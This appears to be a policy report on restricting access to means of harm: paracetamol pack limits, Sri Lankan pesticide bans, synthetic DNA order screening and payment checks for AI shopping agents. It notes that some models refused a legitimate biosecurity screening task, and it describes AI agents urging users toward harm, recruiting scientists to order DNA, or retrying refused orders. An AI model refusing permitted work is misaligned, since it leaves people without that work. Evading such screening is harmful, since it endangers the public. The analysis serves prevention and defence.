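Y is the number of deaths in period t, and Law is 0 before the law took effect and 1 afterwards. β0 is the starting level, β1 is the trend before the law, β2 is any sudden step when it took effect, β3 is any change in the trend afterwards, and ε is the remaining error. Extending the pre-law trend past the date of the law gives the number of deaths expected without it.

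*A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research* (Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith, 2013) used this method on quarterly deaths in England and Wales from 1993 to 2009, counting suicides and deaths where the coroner could not establish intent. It found about 17 fewer paracetamol deaths a quarter than expected from the earlier trend.

| Outcome after the law | Estimated change | Main doubt |
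|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol deaths | 765 fewer over 11 years (43 per cent) | 36 per cent if deaths would otherwise have stayed level |
| Registrations for a liver transplant | 482 fewer (61 per cent) | Not statistically significant on the same cautious assumption |
| Liver transplants | About 3 fewer a quarter | Not statistically significant |
| Non-fatal overdoses treated in Oxford | No fall | One hospital only |

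The abstract applies the 61 per cent to transplants themselves, but the detailed results show that it refers to registrations.

The Oxford figures suggest that people took overdoses about as often as before but came to less harm. This fits the earlier finding by Hawton and colleagues that large paracetamol overdoses became 20 per cent less common in the second and third years. Better hospital treatment may also have saved some of these patients, but treatment improves gradually, so it would not cause a sudden change.

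### Was the fall already under way?

Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, found that the death rate from paracetamol poisoning fell from a peak of 8.8 per million in 1997, the year before the law, to 5.3 in 2004. The rate showed a clear downward step around the time of the law. To check whether the fall was specific to paracetamol, they calculated the yearly ratio of death rates from other causes to the paracetamol rate. They found no change in the ratios for aspirin and antidepressants after the law, so the law might simply have coincided with a general decline in fatal poisoning.

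Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, replied that the comparisons were misleading. The law covered aspirin too, so a similar fall in aspirin deaths could be further evidence that it worked. Doctors were also changing which antidepressants they prescribed. And a study that cannot detect a difference does not prove there is none. These objections are sound, but Gunnell later co-wrote the 2013 study, so the reply and that study are not independent defences of the law.

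The 2013 study partly answers Morgan and colleagues. Deaths from other drugs also fell after 1998, by 25 per cent, but without a sudden drop, and adjusting for them barely changed the result for paracetamol. However, manufacturers had begun changing their packs in January 1998. When Gunnell and colleagues moved the start date back to then, the downward trend in deaths remained but the sudden drop disappeared. This weakens the best evidence for separating the law's effect from the wider decline, but it doesn't refute that effect, because a gradual change in packs could well produce a gradual fall in deaths.

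Buckley and Gunnell called the changes "far more modest than hoped" and cited two Scottish studies that found no change. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025), an overview of 20 systematic reviews, reports that hospital admissions fell by 11 to 31 per cent in five of six studies of pack-size limits, while results for deaths were mixed. The law probably saved lives, but the figure of 765 depends on a rising trend that might not have continued for another 11 years.

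### Sri Lanka's pesticide bans

In the mid-1990s Sri Lanka had one of the highest suicide rates in the world. About four in five suicides involved pesticides, which many small farmers kept at home. The government banned several groups of pesticides between 1984 and 1998, and annual suicides fell by 44 per cent between 1995 and 2005.

*Reflections on the trends of suicide in Sri Lanka, 1997–2022* (Bandara, Wickrama and colleagues, 2024) reports that the country's suicide rate fell from 38 per 100,000 people in 1997 to 15 in 2022. It cites an estimate that Sri Lanka has prevented 93,000 deaths since the mid-1990s, mostly through the pesticide bans. The estimate depends on an assumption about what would otherwise have happened over more than two decades, but a fall in the rate of more than half would be remarkable in any country.

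The government phased out three more pesticides between 2008 and 2011. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe, Chang and colleagues, 2017) projected the 2001–2010 trend forward and compared it with what happened next.

| Suicides in 2015 | Difference from the expected number | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| By pesticide | 937 fewer | 574 to 1,389 fewer |
| By other methods | 394 more | 188 to 578 more |
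| All | 495 fewer | 191 to 828 fewer |

The rows come from separate models, so they don't add up exactly. The paper's text gives the rise in other methods as 645, which contradicts its table of results. Unemployment was falling throughout the period, which may have helped, but Knipe and colleagues argue that a steady improvement could not explain such an abrupt change.

Hospital records show a similar pattern. Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues (2024), in *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka*, studied 79,780 patients at ten rural hospitals between 2002 and 2019. After the phased bans, the death rate among patients poisoned by pesticides fell by 67 per cent, and pesticides accounted for a smaller share of all poisonings.

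Further bans between 2013 and 2016 had no such benefit. The government chose those products for reasons unrelated to poisoning, and the proportion of pesticide poisoning patients who died rose afterwards. Fewer hospitals were contributing data by then, so the increase is less certain than the earlier fall. Still, bans seem to save lives only if officials choose which products to ban based on evidence about deaths.

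### Did people switch to other methods?

Some people probably switched to other methods. If switching caused the whole rise in suicides by other methods in 2015, it offset about two-fifths of the fall in pesticide suicides. Noghrehchi and colleagues also saw a shift towards medicines and household chemicals, mainly among young men. Since 2016, the suicide rate among Sri Lankan men has been rising again through methods that pesticide rules don't affect. Bandara and colleagues think switching may partly explain this, but Sri Lanka also went through a pandemic and a severe economic crisis in those years.

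Other countries have seen less switching between methods. The systematic review *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* found that after pesticide restrictions, suicides by other methods fell in Germany and South Korea and did not change in Finland, Crete or Inner Mongolia.

*Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* also summarizes 62 evaluations of restrictions on poisons, including gases and medicines. The median change was a fall of 1.18 per 100,000 in suicides by poisoning but only 0.09 in suicides overall. The smaller overall fall doesn't prove that people switched to other methods, because the overall rate also depends on employment, alcohol use and many other factors. But it is a good reason not to count every prevented poisoning as a life saved.

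### The effect on farming

Sri Lanka's rice yields rose over the period that Knipe and colleagues studied, even though the country banned these pesticides. This is only modest evidence that the bans did not reduce harvests, because yields might have risen faster without them and other crops may have fared differently. The government also cut import quotas by a third each year, which gave farmers time to adjust.

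Other governments seem convinced by the record. In September 2026 Bangladesh and India announced bans on one of the three pesticides that Sri Lanka had phased out, joining more than 70 other countries. In *Bangladesh and India ban toxic pesticide to boost suicide prevention* (2026), WHO predicts that these bans will save thousands of lives and reports that bans in South Korea, Malaysia and Sri Lanka reduced suicides without harming farm productivity.

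### Why a short delay can save a life

Suicidal crises are often brief. If a person cannot act at once, the crisis may pass, or someone may have time to help. Gunnell and colleagues interviewed 60 patients at an Oxford hospital who had taken larger paracetamol overdoses. Half had acted within an hour of first thinking of overdosing, and seven had considered it for more than a week.

Those answers show how quickly people acted, but not how long the crisis would have lasted if something had delayed them. Most of the patients also said that smaller packs would not have stopped them. But the researchers could interview only people who had reached hospital after a large overdose, so the sample excluded anyone the limits had deterred.

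A simple model shows why the length of the crisis matters so much. Suppose the intention lasts m hours on average and has the same chance of ending in every hour. The chance that it outlasts a delay of d hours is then:

P(still intends to act) = e^(−d/m)

In an example with invented numbers, an intention to act that lasts one hour on average has only a 5 per cent chance of outlasting a three-hour delay. If the intention lasts 30 days on average, as a patient planner's might, the chance is more than 99 per cent, so the delay would rarely stop that person.

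The model's main assumption doesn't hold when someone is being coached, because each new conversation can revive an intention that was fading. It also doesn't hold when someone is paid to run an errand, because that person isn't in a passing crisis and the fee will still be available after a delay. A delay can help in these cases only if somebody uses the time, such as a relative who notices a change or a hiring platform that reviews the task.

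Even when a crisis passes, another may follow. *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, a study of hospital patients in New South Wales, Australia, found high rates of repeated self-poisoning and concluded that pack limits were unlikely to change those rates. It recommends follow-up care for people who have survived an overdose.

### Banning a product or limiting each sale

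A ban should hinder someone who plans ahead as well as someone in crisis, because shops no longer sell the product to either, though old stock may remain in homes and sheds for a while. A sales limit works only if the buyer doesn't try very hard to get round it, and Hawton and colleagues accepted that the British law would not stop someone determined to do so.

Steeg and colleagues report that pesticide bans worked better than licensing. They also describe a review of five studies on restricting access to pesticides without banning them. Only one was large enough to detect an effect, and it found none.

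Tightening a sales limit may not achieve much either. Ireland introduced stricter pack limits than the UK's in 2001, but Gunnell and colleagues found that overdoses in the two countries were about the same size. *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* estimates that UK hospitals still see about 50,000 paracetamol overdoses a year.

British ministers have drawn a similar conclusion. The health minister Gill (2026) said in a parliamentary answer, *Paracetamol*, that the medicines regulator had judged in a 2024 review that smaller packs would add no protection under the present sales rules. Much of the guidance on how shops should sell painkillers is voluntary. Ahmed (2026) said in an earlier answer, also titled *Paracetamol*, that the government's expert advisers had recommended both education and legislation against excessive sales. By May 2026 the regulator was exploring such legislation.

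Gunnell and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect shop staff to recognise a customer in distress and do much beyond refusing an excessive sale. But anyone worried about someone can ask them directly about suicidal thoughts, as the head of the charity Papyrus advises in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *MHRA is ‘exploring legislative actions’ to restrict paracetamol sales, says health minister*.

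A ban is the stronger measure, but it is practical only where lawful users can manage without the product, as Sri Lanka's rice farmers apparently could. So many people use paracetamol safely for everyday pain that a limit on each sale may be the most the public would accept.

### When a chatbot does the urging

Pack limits and bans apply equally whether a person acts alone or after encouragement from a chatbot. But a chatbot could reduce the benefit of a delay, because the person can keep talking to it while they wait. The conversations alleged in the Gavalas suit lasted about two months, far longer than any delay at a shop. Restrictions on buying would therefore work best if the chatbot's provider also ended the harmful conversation and connected the user with a person who could help.

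It is much less clear how well this protection would carry over to violence against someone else. The British and Sri Lankan studies measured suicide and self-harm, not attacks directed by another person or a chatbot. Many people in a suicidal crisis are ambivalent about dying, and a delay gives them time to change their minds. The victim of an attack has to rely on the attacker to reconsider, and the attacker may be angry, deluded or expecting payment.

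Bans should carry over better than sales limits because they don't depend on the buyer's state of mind. Police could begin to measure the difference by recording, in attempted poisoning cases, whether a chatbot or an online contact urged the suspect on and whether a sales rule delayed the attempt.

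## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A company that makes synthetic DNA can tell something about what a customer might use it for, because each customer has to send the exact sequence, the string of chemical letters, they want made. Researchers order synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and medicines. The fear is that someone could order the genetic material of a dangerous pathogen, though there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), private companies began taking steps against misuse after scientists made poliovirus from synthetic genetic material in 2002.

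### A chokepoint with few suppliers

Staff of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity work, argue in IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) that DNA is the best place to intervene. They and their research partners assessed more than 200 other points, including ordinary laboratory equipment, and found none as promising. Only about 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA, and roughly 70 per cent of them are in China, the United States and the European Union. Each order also identifies the product and the customer.

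Checking the DNA sequence is especially useful against harm carried out through intermediaries, because an unwitting buyer can pass an identity check but the buyer's beliefs don't affect the sequence. Sellers of medicines, pesticides and explosives precursors don't get such direct evidence of possible harm from the product ordered.

Synthetic DNA is also of little use to most hired strangers, because working with it takes laboratory skill. IFP describes a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks. Access to mid-2025 AI models did not substantially help them with the full set of tasks, although those with access did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. Models have improved a great deal since. For now, an AI agent would probably need a trained scientist or a commercial laboratory as its intermediary, not someone from RentAHuman. Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on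 contract laboratories for similar reasons (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

AI companies have asked for compulsory screening. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) is an open letter from June signed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, among many others. The signatories ask Congress to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, and to keep records so that investigators can trace a threat that screening misses. They call the evidence on present-day biological risk from AI "genuinely mixed" and say that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI.

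AI companies give up little by requesting rules for another industry. But executives of DNA suppliers such as Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies also signed, and their companies would have to follow the rules. These suppliers also have a commercial interest in a law, because it would impose the same costs on competitors that don't screen.

### The two checks

Suppliers that screen orders compare each sequence with databases of sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins. A sequence that matches is called a sequence of concern. A match doesn't prove bad intent, because vaccine developers often need parts of the target pathogen's genetic code.

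The customer check then has to distinguish those researchers from other customers. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares American, British, industry and international guidance and finds broad agreement that suppliers should verify every customer's identity. If an order contains a sequence of concern, they should also verify that the customer belongs to a legitimate institution and has a legitimate use for the sequence.

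Checking the sequence first spares most customers the stricter check, which reduces false alarms in the same way as licences for explosives precursors.

Checking customers accounts for most of the cost of screening. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) gives British estimates for gene-length orders of £0.10 per order to check the sequence and £0.95 to check the customer. For orders that the sequence check has flagged, the estimates are £0.53 for the sequence and £73 for the customer.

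### How many orders go unscreened

Experts estimate that suppliers do not screen about 20 per cent of synthetic DNA orders, according to ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026). This is a rough estimate of the share of orders, not companies. The largest suppliers handle many orders and are more likely to screen, so the share of companies that don't screen could be well above 20 per cent. The share of companies matters more for security, because someone planning harm needs only one supplier that doesn't screen.

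Screening can work well. In June 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ordered test material that included a sequence from a dangerous virus. NIST reports that the supplier flagged the order and required a follow-up check on the customer. But in other tests, some suppliers filled orders they should have questioned.

IFP sets a target for 2030 of more than 80 per cent of companies screening, with 90 per cent of suppliers recognising sequences of concern in realistic tests. A simple calculation shows what such figures might achieve. If a share c of suppliers screen, and those suppliers catch a share e of dangerous orders, the chance that an order placed at random gets through is:

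p = 1 − c × e

With c at 80 per cent and e at 90 per cent, p is 28 per cent. But a person whose order fails may try again. If the chance of another attempt after each refusal is r, the chance of eventually succeeding is:

P(success) = p / (1 − r × (1 − p))

If half of refused buyers try again, the chance of success rises to 44 per cent, and if nine in ten do, to 80 per cent. Refusing an order without reporting it may therefore achieve little against an AI agent, which loses almost nothing by trying again. A prompt report makes another attempt less likely, because police can visit the person who placed the order.

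In Sentinel Bio's own, more detailed model, which also accounts for deterrence and arrest, screening brings almost no benefit when only a few suppliers do it, but the benefit grows quickly once more than 50 to 60 per cent take part. This fits poorly with the essay's comparison to LoJack, a hidden tracking device that reportedly cut car theft in American cities although fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one. LoJack led police to the stolen car, but they have nothing to follow if a supplier neither screens nor keeps records. The comparison therefore supports compulsory records at least as much as it supports screening.

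### From voluntary practice to a funding rule

Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen orders voluntarily, and the US government issued its own recommendations in 2010, according to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025). ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes an April 2024 White House rule that required scientists with federal life sciences grants to buy from suppliers that screen. Suppliers only had to declare that they did so. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

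The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. It will take full effect in October 2027, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. NIST will test the screening systems, and suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from federal grants for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

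Independent testing is the main improvement, because a supplier's own declaration is weak evidence that its checks work. The policy still covers only buyers with federal money, so a privately funded laboratory, a company or an individual can buy from a supplier outside the scheme. A later president could also withdraw the policy without asking Congress, and NIST's duties depend on available funds. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST has the money to do so much so quickly.

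The policy may also weaken deterrence. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the government will publish a list of approved suppliers so that grant holders know where to buy. IFP warns against such lists because they also help dishonest buyers identify suppliers to avoid. A law covering every supplier would largely remove this problem.

### The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act

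Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, proposed such a law, S. 3741, on 29 January 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would apply to anyone who sells synthetic DNA or the machines that make it to customers in the United States, whether or not the customer has a federal grant.

| Subject | What S. 3741 would require |
|---|---|
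| Rules | The Commerce Department issues them within a year and reviews them at least every two years |
| Orders | Suppliers screen for listed sequences of concern and can compare suspicious orders through a shared system that protects privacy |
| Customers | Suppliers verify identity and legitimacy |
| Audits | Inspectors check past decisions and run adversarial tests at random intervals |
| Failure | A grace period to fix problems, then loss of approved status |
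| Penalties | Up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organisation |

The random tests are probably the most valuable part because they would show Congress how often DNA suppliers screen orders successfully. No such figure is public for sellers of explosives precursors.

The bill, S. 3741, has not become law. PolicySoup's *S. 3741 (119th)* (2026) lists it as being in the Senate Commerce Committee, and a limited search up to early December found no sign that it had left. A related bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August and then went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants the sponsors to merge the bills and pass the result early in the next Congress.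 It also wants the law to cover American suppliers' sales to foreign customers, which S. 3741 does not cover.

A narrower bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act (H.R. 3029), has got further. The House passed it in July, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*. It would authorise $5 million a year for NIST's work on screening from 2027 to 2031, and the Senate referred it to committee on 21 July, according to BillTrack50. The money could ease the shortage Endy worries about, but the bill would not require any supplier to screen.

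### Europe and Britain

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a European Biotech Act that would require suppliers to assess whether customers have a legitimate need for biotechnology products of concern. Acelas and colleagues reported in July 2026 that the act was still a draft and that no jurisdiction explicitly required suppliers to screen customers. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and its government has since named compulsory screening as a priority, according to IFP. New Zealand has introduced legislation.

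British researchers estimate that compulsory screening would bring the UK £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, or a net £150 million a year over 20 years. The estimate depends heavily on how likely a deliberate pandemic is and how much of that risk screening removes, and nobody can measure either directly. But a pandemic is so costly that screening could be worthwhile even if it only slightly reduced the chance of one.

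### Can AI check the customers?

Acelas and colleagues tested whether AI could do the slow part of a customer check. They built 41 profiles from real researchers and paired each with a simulated order for a sequence of concern. Five language models, with and without access to specialist databases, had to confirm each customer's affiliation, type of institution and email domain, check sanctions lists, and find earlier work relevant to the order. Two of the paper's co-authors did the same tasks by hand.

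| Measure | Best AI set-up | Human screeners |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions on whether to flag a concern | 90.2 per cent | 89.0 per cent |
| Time per customer, including human review | 2.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |
| Cost per customer, including human review | $1.18 | $14.04 |

The accuracy figures are too close to rank, because with 41 profiles the study could reliably detect only differences of about 10 to 14 percentage points. The lead author decided which answers were correct and often knew whether a person or a model had written them. The human screeners knew the field but had no specific training for the task, and the researchers had spent far more effort refining the models' instructions. One author runs Aclid, which sells screening software.

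Both error rates are high for a security check. Each customer's report involves four decisions, so if mistakes were independent, about 34 per cent of the AI's reports (1 − 0.902⁴) and 37 per cent of the people's would contain at least one. Mistakes probably cluster in difficult cases, which would make the true shares lower.

The researchers examined 126 wrong decisions by people and models. In 40 per cent of them, the screener did not apply the study's criteria, and in another 26 per cent, the screener missed information that others found. Only one error came from misreading a source. The models also missed warning signs in email addresses more often for Chinese customers (15 per cent) than for customers elsewhere (under 5 per cent), mostly because they accepted reputable researchers who used personal accounts.

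Some of the decisions counted as mistakes may have been good judgement. Carter and colleagues heard from suppliers that legitimate scientists in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal addresses too, and they consider email checks unreliable. A model that always followed the study's rule would score better but also flag more honest people.

The saving depends on how the reviewer uses the AI's report. In the best set-up, the reviewer took about 1.2 minutes to decide whether to ship, refuse or ask for more documents, but the study did not assess whether those decisions were right. A reviewer who sees hundreds of tidy reports may stop reading them carefully. The estimate also leaves out the cost of contacting customers who need a follow-up.

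Nearly all the profiles described honest researchers. In a small extra test with an invented customer, eight of the ten AI set-ups accepted part of a false identity. The models were released before November 2025, so newer ones may do better. Some newer models may also refuse the screening task, since the researchers had to exclude several that often declined it on biosecurity grounds. The results support the paper's modest proposal for a trial in which AI gathers the information and people make the decision.

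### Cost, privacy and small laboratories

If the AI results hold up in practice, cost becomes a weak objection for most suppliers. IFP puts a typical gene-length order at $70 to $210, so a $1.18 check would add less than 2 per cent. Suppliers also would not need to repeat the full check for every order from a known customer.

Privacy is harder to protect. A sequence can reveal a company's unpublished research, and suppliers will have to keep records for years. S. 3741 would exempt customer information sent to the shared system from public records requests, but that would not prevent a data breach. A flagged order may also bring an innocent scientist to the FBI's attention. Regulators could reduce this harm by limiting how long the authorities may keep reports that produce no evidence of wrongdoing.

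Screening is a greater burden for new companies and students, who may have none of the publications, official email addresses or biosafety officers that can vouch for a professor's work at a famous university. Carter and colleagues' customer forms accept other evidence, such as grants, licences or biosafety training, because the team learned that even some highly reputable laboratories have no formal approval process. This flexibility is fairer, but it leaves more to the judgement of a supplier's staff. A credential that researchers earn once and use with every supplier would help small laboratories most.

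Large suppliers might also shape the rules to suit themselves. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists this regulatory capture among the main policy risks. Standards that only companies with big compliance departments could meet would drive out small competitors without necessarily improving security, so free screening tools and technical help for small suppliers are worth public money.

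### Foreign suppliers and machines in the laboratory

American law cannot directly control suppliers that sell only outside the United States, and about a third of suppliers of gene-length DNA are in China. Access to the American market gives Washington some influence over foreign suppliers. One German supplier that IFP spoke to adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. Hopkins expects such incentives to spread screening without a treaty. These incentives will have the least effect on suppliers with no American customers, so European and Chinese rules matter.

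Benchtop synthesisers let a laboratory make DNA itself, so no supplier sees each order. The November policy requires new machines bought with federal money to block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. But according to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy does not cover machines already in use, and manufacturers are encouraged but not required to take those back. In June, IFP wrote that nobody was working full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers.

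Once a DNA synthesizer is in the laboratory, the buyer's institution becomes the main human check on its use. In its guidance on the 2024 framework, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security advises manufacturers to verify that an institution will help restrict its machines to legitimate users. A university could do this by giving each user an account and recording every job.

Gronvall also notes that people can create a dangerous pathogen without synthetic DNA, and she wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. Monrad and colleagues, who strongly support screening, accept that advances in technology could make it less reliable than they had hoped. Screening is still worth doing, but governments should not treat it as a substitute for preparing for a pandemic.

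### When a real scientist orders for someone else

Checks that a customer belongs to a legitimate institution are weakest when an AI agent persuades a real university scientist to order DNA for a supposed partner company, because the scientist's name, email address, publications and institution are all genuine.

Screeners would still see the sequence, and it might not fit the scientist's work. Acelas and colleagues included researchers whose past work did not match their simulated orders, and expected screeners to notice. This check is useful, but scientists often move into new areas, and an agent could look for someone whose research matches the order.

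Suppliers can also ask who will use the DNA. The forms that Carter and colleagues helped develop for the non-profit IBBIS ask every new customer whether they are the intended end user. If they aren't, they must give information about the end user when ordering a sequence of concern. An unwitting scientist would name the partner company, which the supplier could then check, but a knowing accomplice could lie. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that these methods rely on the customer's disclosure and call this the least developed part of customer screening. Customers often describe the intended use only as "research purposes".

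A biosafety officer at the scientist's institution is more likely than the supplier to notice that something is wrong. The officer can ask which project the DNA is for and whether it will leave the building, and can visit the laboratory. Suppliers could require the officer's approval for the most dangerous sequences, or an outside reviewer's approval if the laboratory has no biosafety officer. This requirement would delay some urgent research, but few orders would need approval.

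S. 3741 could weaken this safeguard if regulators are careless. It would let suppliers offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record, which makes sense for routine orders. But an AI agent that needed a scientist to order on its behalf would look for one at such an institution. The faster route should exclude sequences of concern, whatever the institution's record.

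## When the buyer is an AI agent

Most controls on medicines, chemicals and DNA are designed for orders placed by people. AI agents can now place orders, so an agent that needs a product for a task may not have to hire anyone. It can order the product for its own user, and the courier may be the only other person involved.

Payment companies and AI developers are building systems to show that a real customer has approved such an order. They designed these systems mainly to prevent fraud, in which the customer, the shop or the bank loses money. Diversion controls protect people outside the sale, so the seller needs to know more than who is paying.

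### From June to December 2026

In June 2026, most people could not easily get an agent to complete a purchase. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* that one speaker on an industry panel blamed security checks, a lack of common standards and retailers that blocked outside agents. Others on the panel said the industry had no settled way to verify an agent's identity or decide who should pay when an agent buys something by mistake. OpenAI had also moved away from Instant Checkout, a feature that let people buy products inside ChatGPT.

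Retailers' own assistants were further ahead. According to Pinsent Masons' *Retailers need to respond to the rise of agentic AI in commerce*, Amazon reported that its shopping assistant, Rufus, contributed to nearly $12 billion of annualised sales. Unlike another company's agent, a retailer's assistant works inside the retailer's own systems, so the retailer already knows the customer's account and can apply its usual rules.

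By December, outside agents were buying for ordinary subscribers. On 13 November OpenAI launched a digital wallet for its personal agents, called Dots. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the agent can pay without access to the user's card details. Steele reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the purchase with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan.

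At first, only American subscribers to a plan that starts at $100 a month could use the wallet. On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Those in the United States can use the wallet too, as Keverenge notes in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026).

Shops' fraud filters may still block a Dot's payment, according to Pogorelec's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026), and some retailers ban agents altogether. But fraud filters screen for stolen cards and unusual behaviour, not dangerous purchases. OpenAI is also giving businesses tools and guidance so that they don't block agents by accident.

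For now, the user has to approve every purchase made with the wallet. Steele reports that OpenAI expects people to delegate more of their buying over time. As people stop checking each order, approval will become a weaker safeguard against faulty or hijacked agents.

### How an agent would order wine

Alcohol shows how an agent's purchase works, because adults can buy it legally but sellers have to check the customer's age. *How to prepare for and safeguard AI-driven online alcohol sales* (Brannon, 2026), a commentary by an e-commerce executive, reports that large AI services still offered little alcohol in August 2026. But suppose a wine shop accepts orders from agents.

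A user might ask an agent for two bottles of red wine by Saturday for no more than $40. The agent searches several shops, compares prices and fills a basket. The shop replies with a digitally signed list of the items and the total, so any later change to the order can be detected.

The user then has to authorise the purchase. Google's system for this, AP2, uses a purchase mandate, a signed digital record of what the user has authorised an AI agent to buy. Its technical specification, the *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides this into a checkout mandate, which covers the goods and goes to the shop, and a linked payment mandate, which covers the money and goes to the companies that handle it.

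Ordinary fixed software, not a language model, must control the screen where the user approves both parts. AP2's designers treat the shopping agent as a potential attacker. If a hijacked agent controlled the screen, it could show the user one order and get their signature on another.

Next, the agent sends the payment mandate to the company that holds the user's card details, which checks it and returns a payment credential. The shop compares the checkout mandate with the order it signed, takes the payment and issues a receipt.

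None of this establishes the user's age. Brannon points out that the shop still has to link the order to a separate record showing the customer is old enough. The courier then checks identification at the door and should take the wine back if the check fails.

### Orders placed while the user is away

AP2 also has an autonomous mode, in which the user approves a set of limits instead of a particular order. The limits might name the shops that the agent may use and the most it may spend. *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, an overview of the system, calls this an open mandate. Once the agent has chosen the goods, it signs a closed mandate for that order with its own digital key. The shop should accept the order only if every part of this test is true:

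Accept = S and (H(order) = h) and c₁(order) and … and cₙ(order)

S means that the signatures on both mandates are valid. H(order) is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the order, which changes if anyone alters a single item. The closed mandate contains the expected fingerprint, h. Each c is one of the user's limits, such as a total of no more than $40.

The specification recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. It also forbids an agent from attempting a second order under the same mandate unless the first was rejected. These rules limit the damage that a faulty or hijacked agent can do, but they don't guarantee that the user would have wanted the purchase. Sheppard Mullin's *When AI Clicks “Pay”*, a law firm's commentary, warns that someone who manipulates an agent could get it to make purchases that follow the preset rules but that the user didn't intend.

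### A valid mandate can serve a harmful purpose

A purchase mandate can prove that a customer authorised an order, but not that the customer has an innocent reason for it. The test above doesn't cover what the goods are for, so a man who means to hurt his neighbour can set the limits, approve the order and pass every check. Shop staff might even trust the order more than usual, since several companies have already verified it.

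Developers can add new kinds of limit to AP2 if they define a procedure for evaluating them. A licence requirement would suit this well because software can check that a licence is genuine, current and valid for the product, although no procedure can establish why somebody wants it.

A seller could still ask the user to sign a declaration of the intended use and the final recipient along with the order. A malicious user could lie, but the police would then have a false statement signed by the user. A user whose agent had gone wrong would see questions about a product they had never asked for, and could cancel the order. The seller would have to send the questions directly to the user, because an agent could otherwise fill in plausible answers itself.

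The user's instructions to the agent may sometimes reveal the purpose of a purchase. Verifiable Intent, a record format that Mastercard developed with Google and released in March 2026, links the customer's verified identity to those instructions and to the resulting purchase. But each company sees only the minimum it needs for its role, so the shop may never see the instruction that would have alarmed it. This is reasonable, since most customers would not want a shop to read their conversations with an assistant, but it means the instructions are more likely to help an investigation afterwards than to stop a sale.

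### Recognising agents and their users

The large card networks have schemes that help a shop tell a genuine agent from other automated traffic and find out whom it represents. Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for online shops, describes how a certified agent signs its messages with a digital key and attaches an identity token, a signed file from the card network that identifies the customer. The shop checks that the signature is genuine and that the token has not expired. It also checks that the token belongs to this particular message, so that a thief cannot copy it into another order. The shop can then look the customer up in its own records.

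Mastercard's scheme is called Agent Pay. Visa's, called Intelligent Commerce, can also pass on details of the customer's device, location and loyalty accounts. In April 2026, American Express launched a similar scheme that lets cardholders see in an app which agents they have authorised.

Mastercard's guide also explains that an agent cannot pay with a card the customer has saved at the shop, even after logging in to the customer's account. It has to use a payment token made for agents, because otherwise the card's issuer could not tell that software had made the purchase. An issuer that knows an agent is buying could apply stricter checks to unusual orders.

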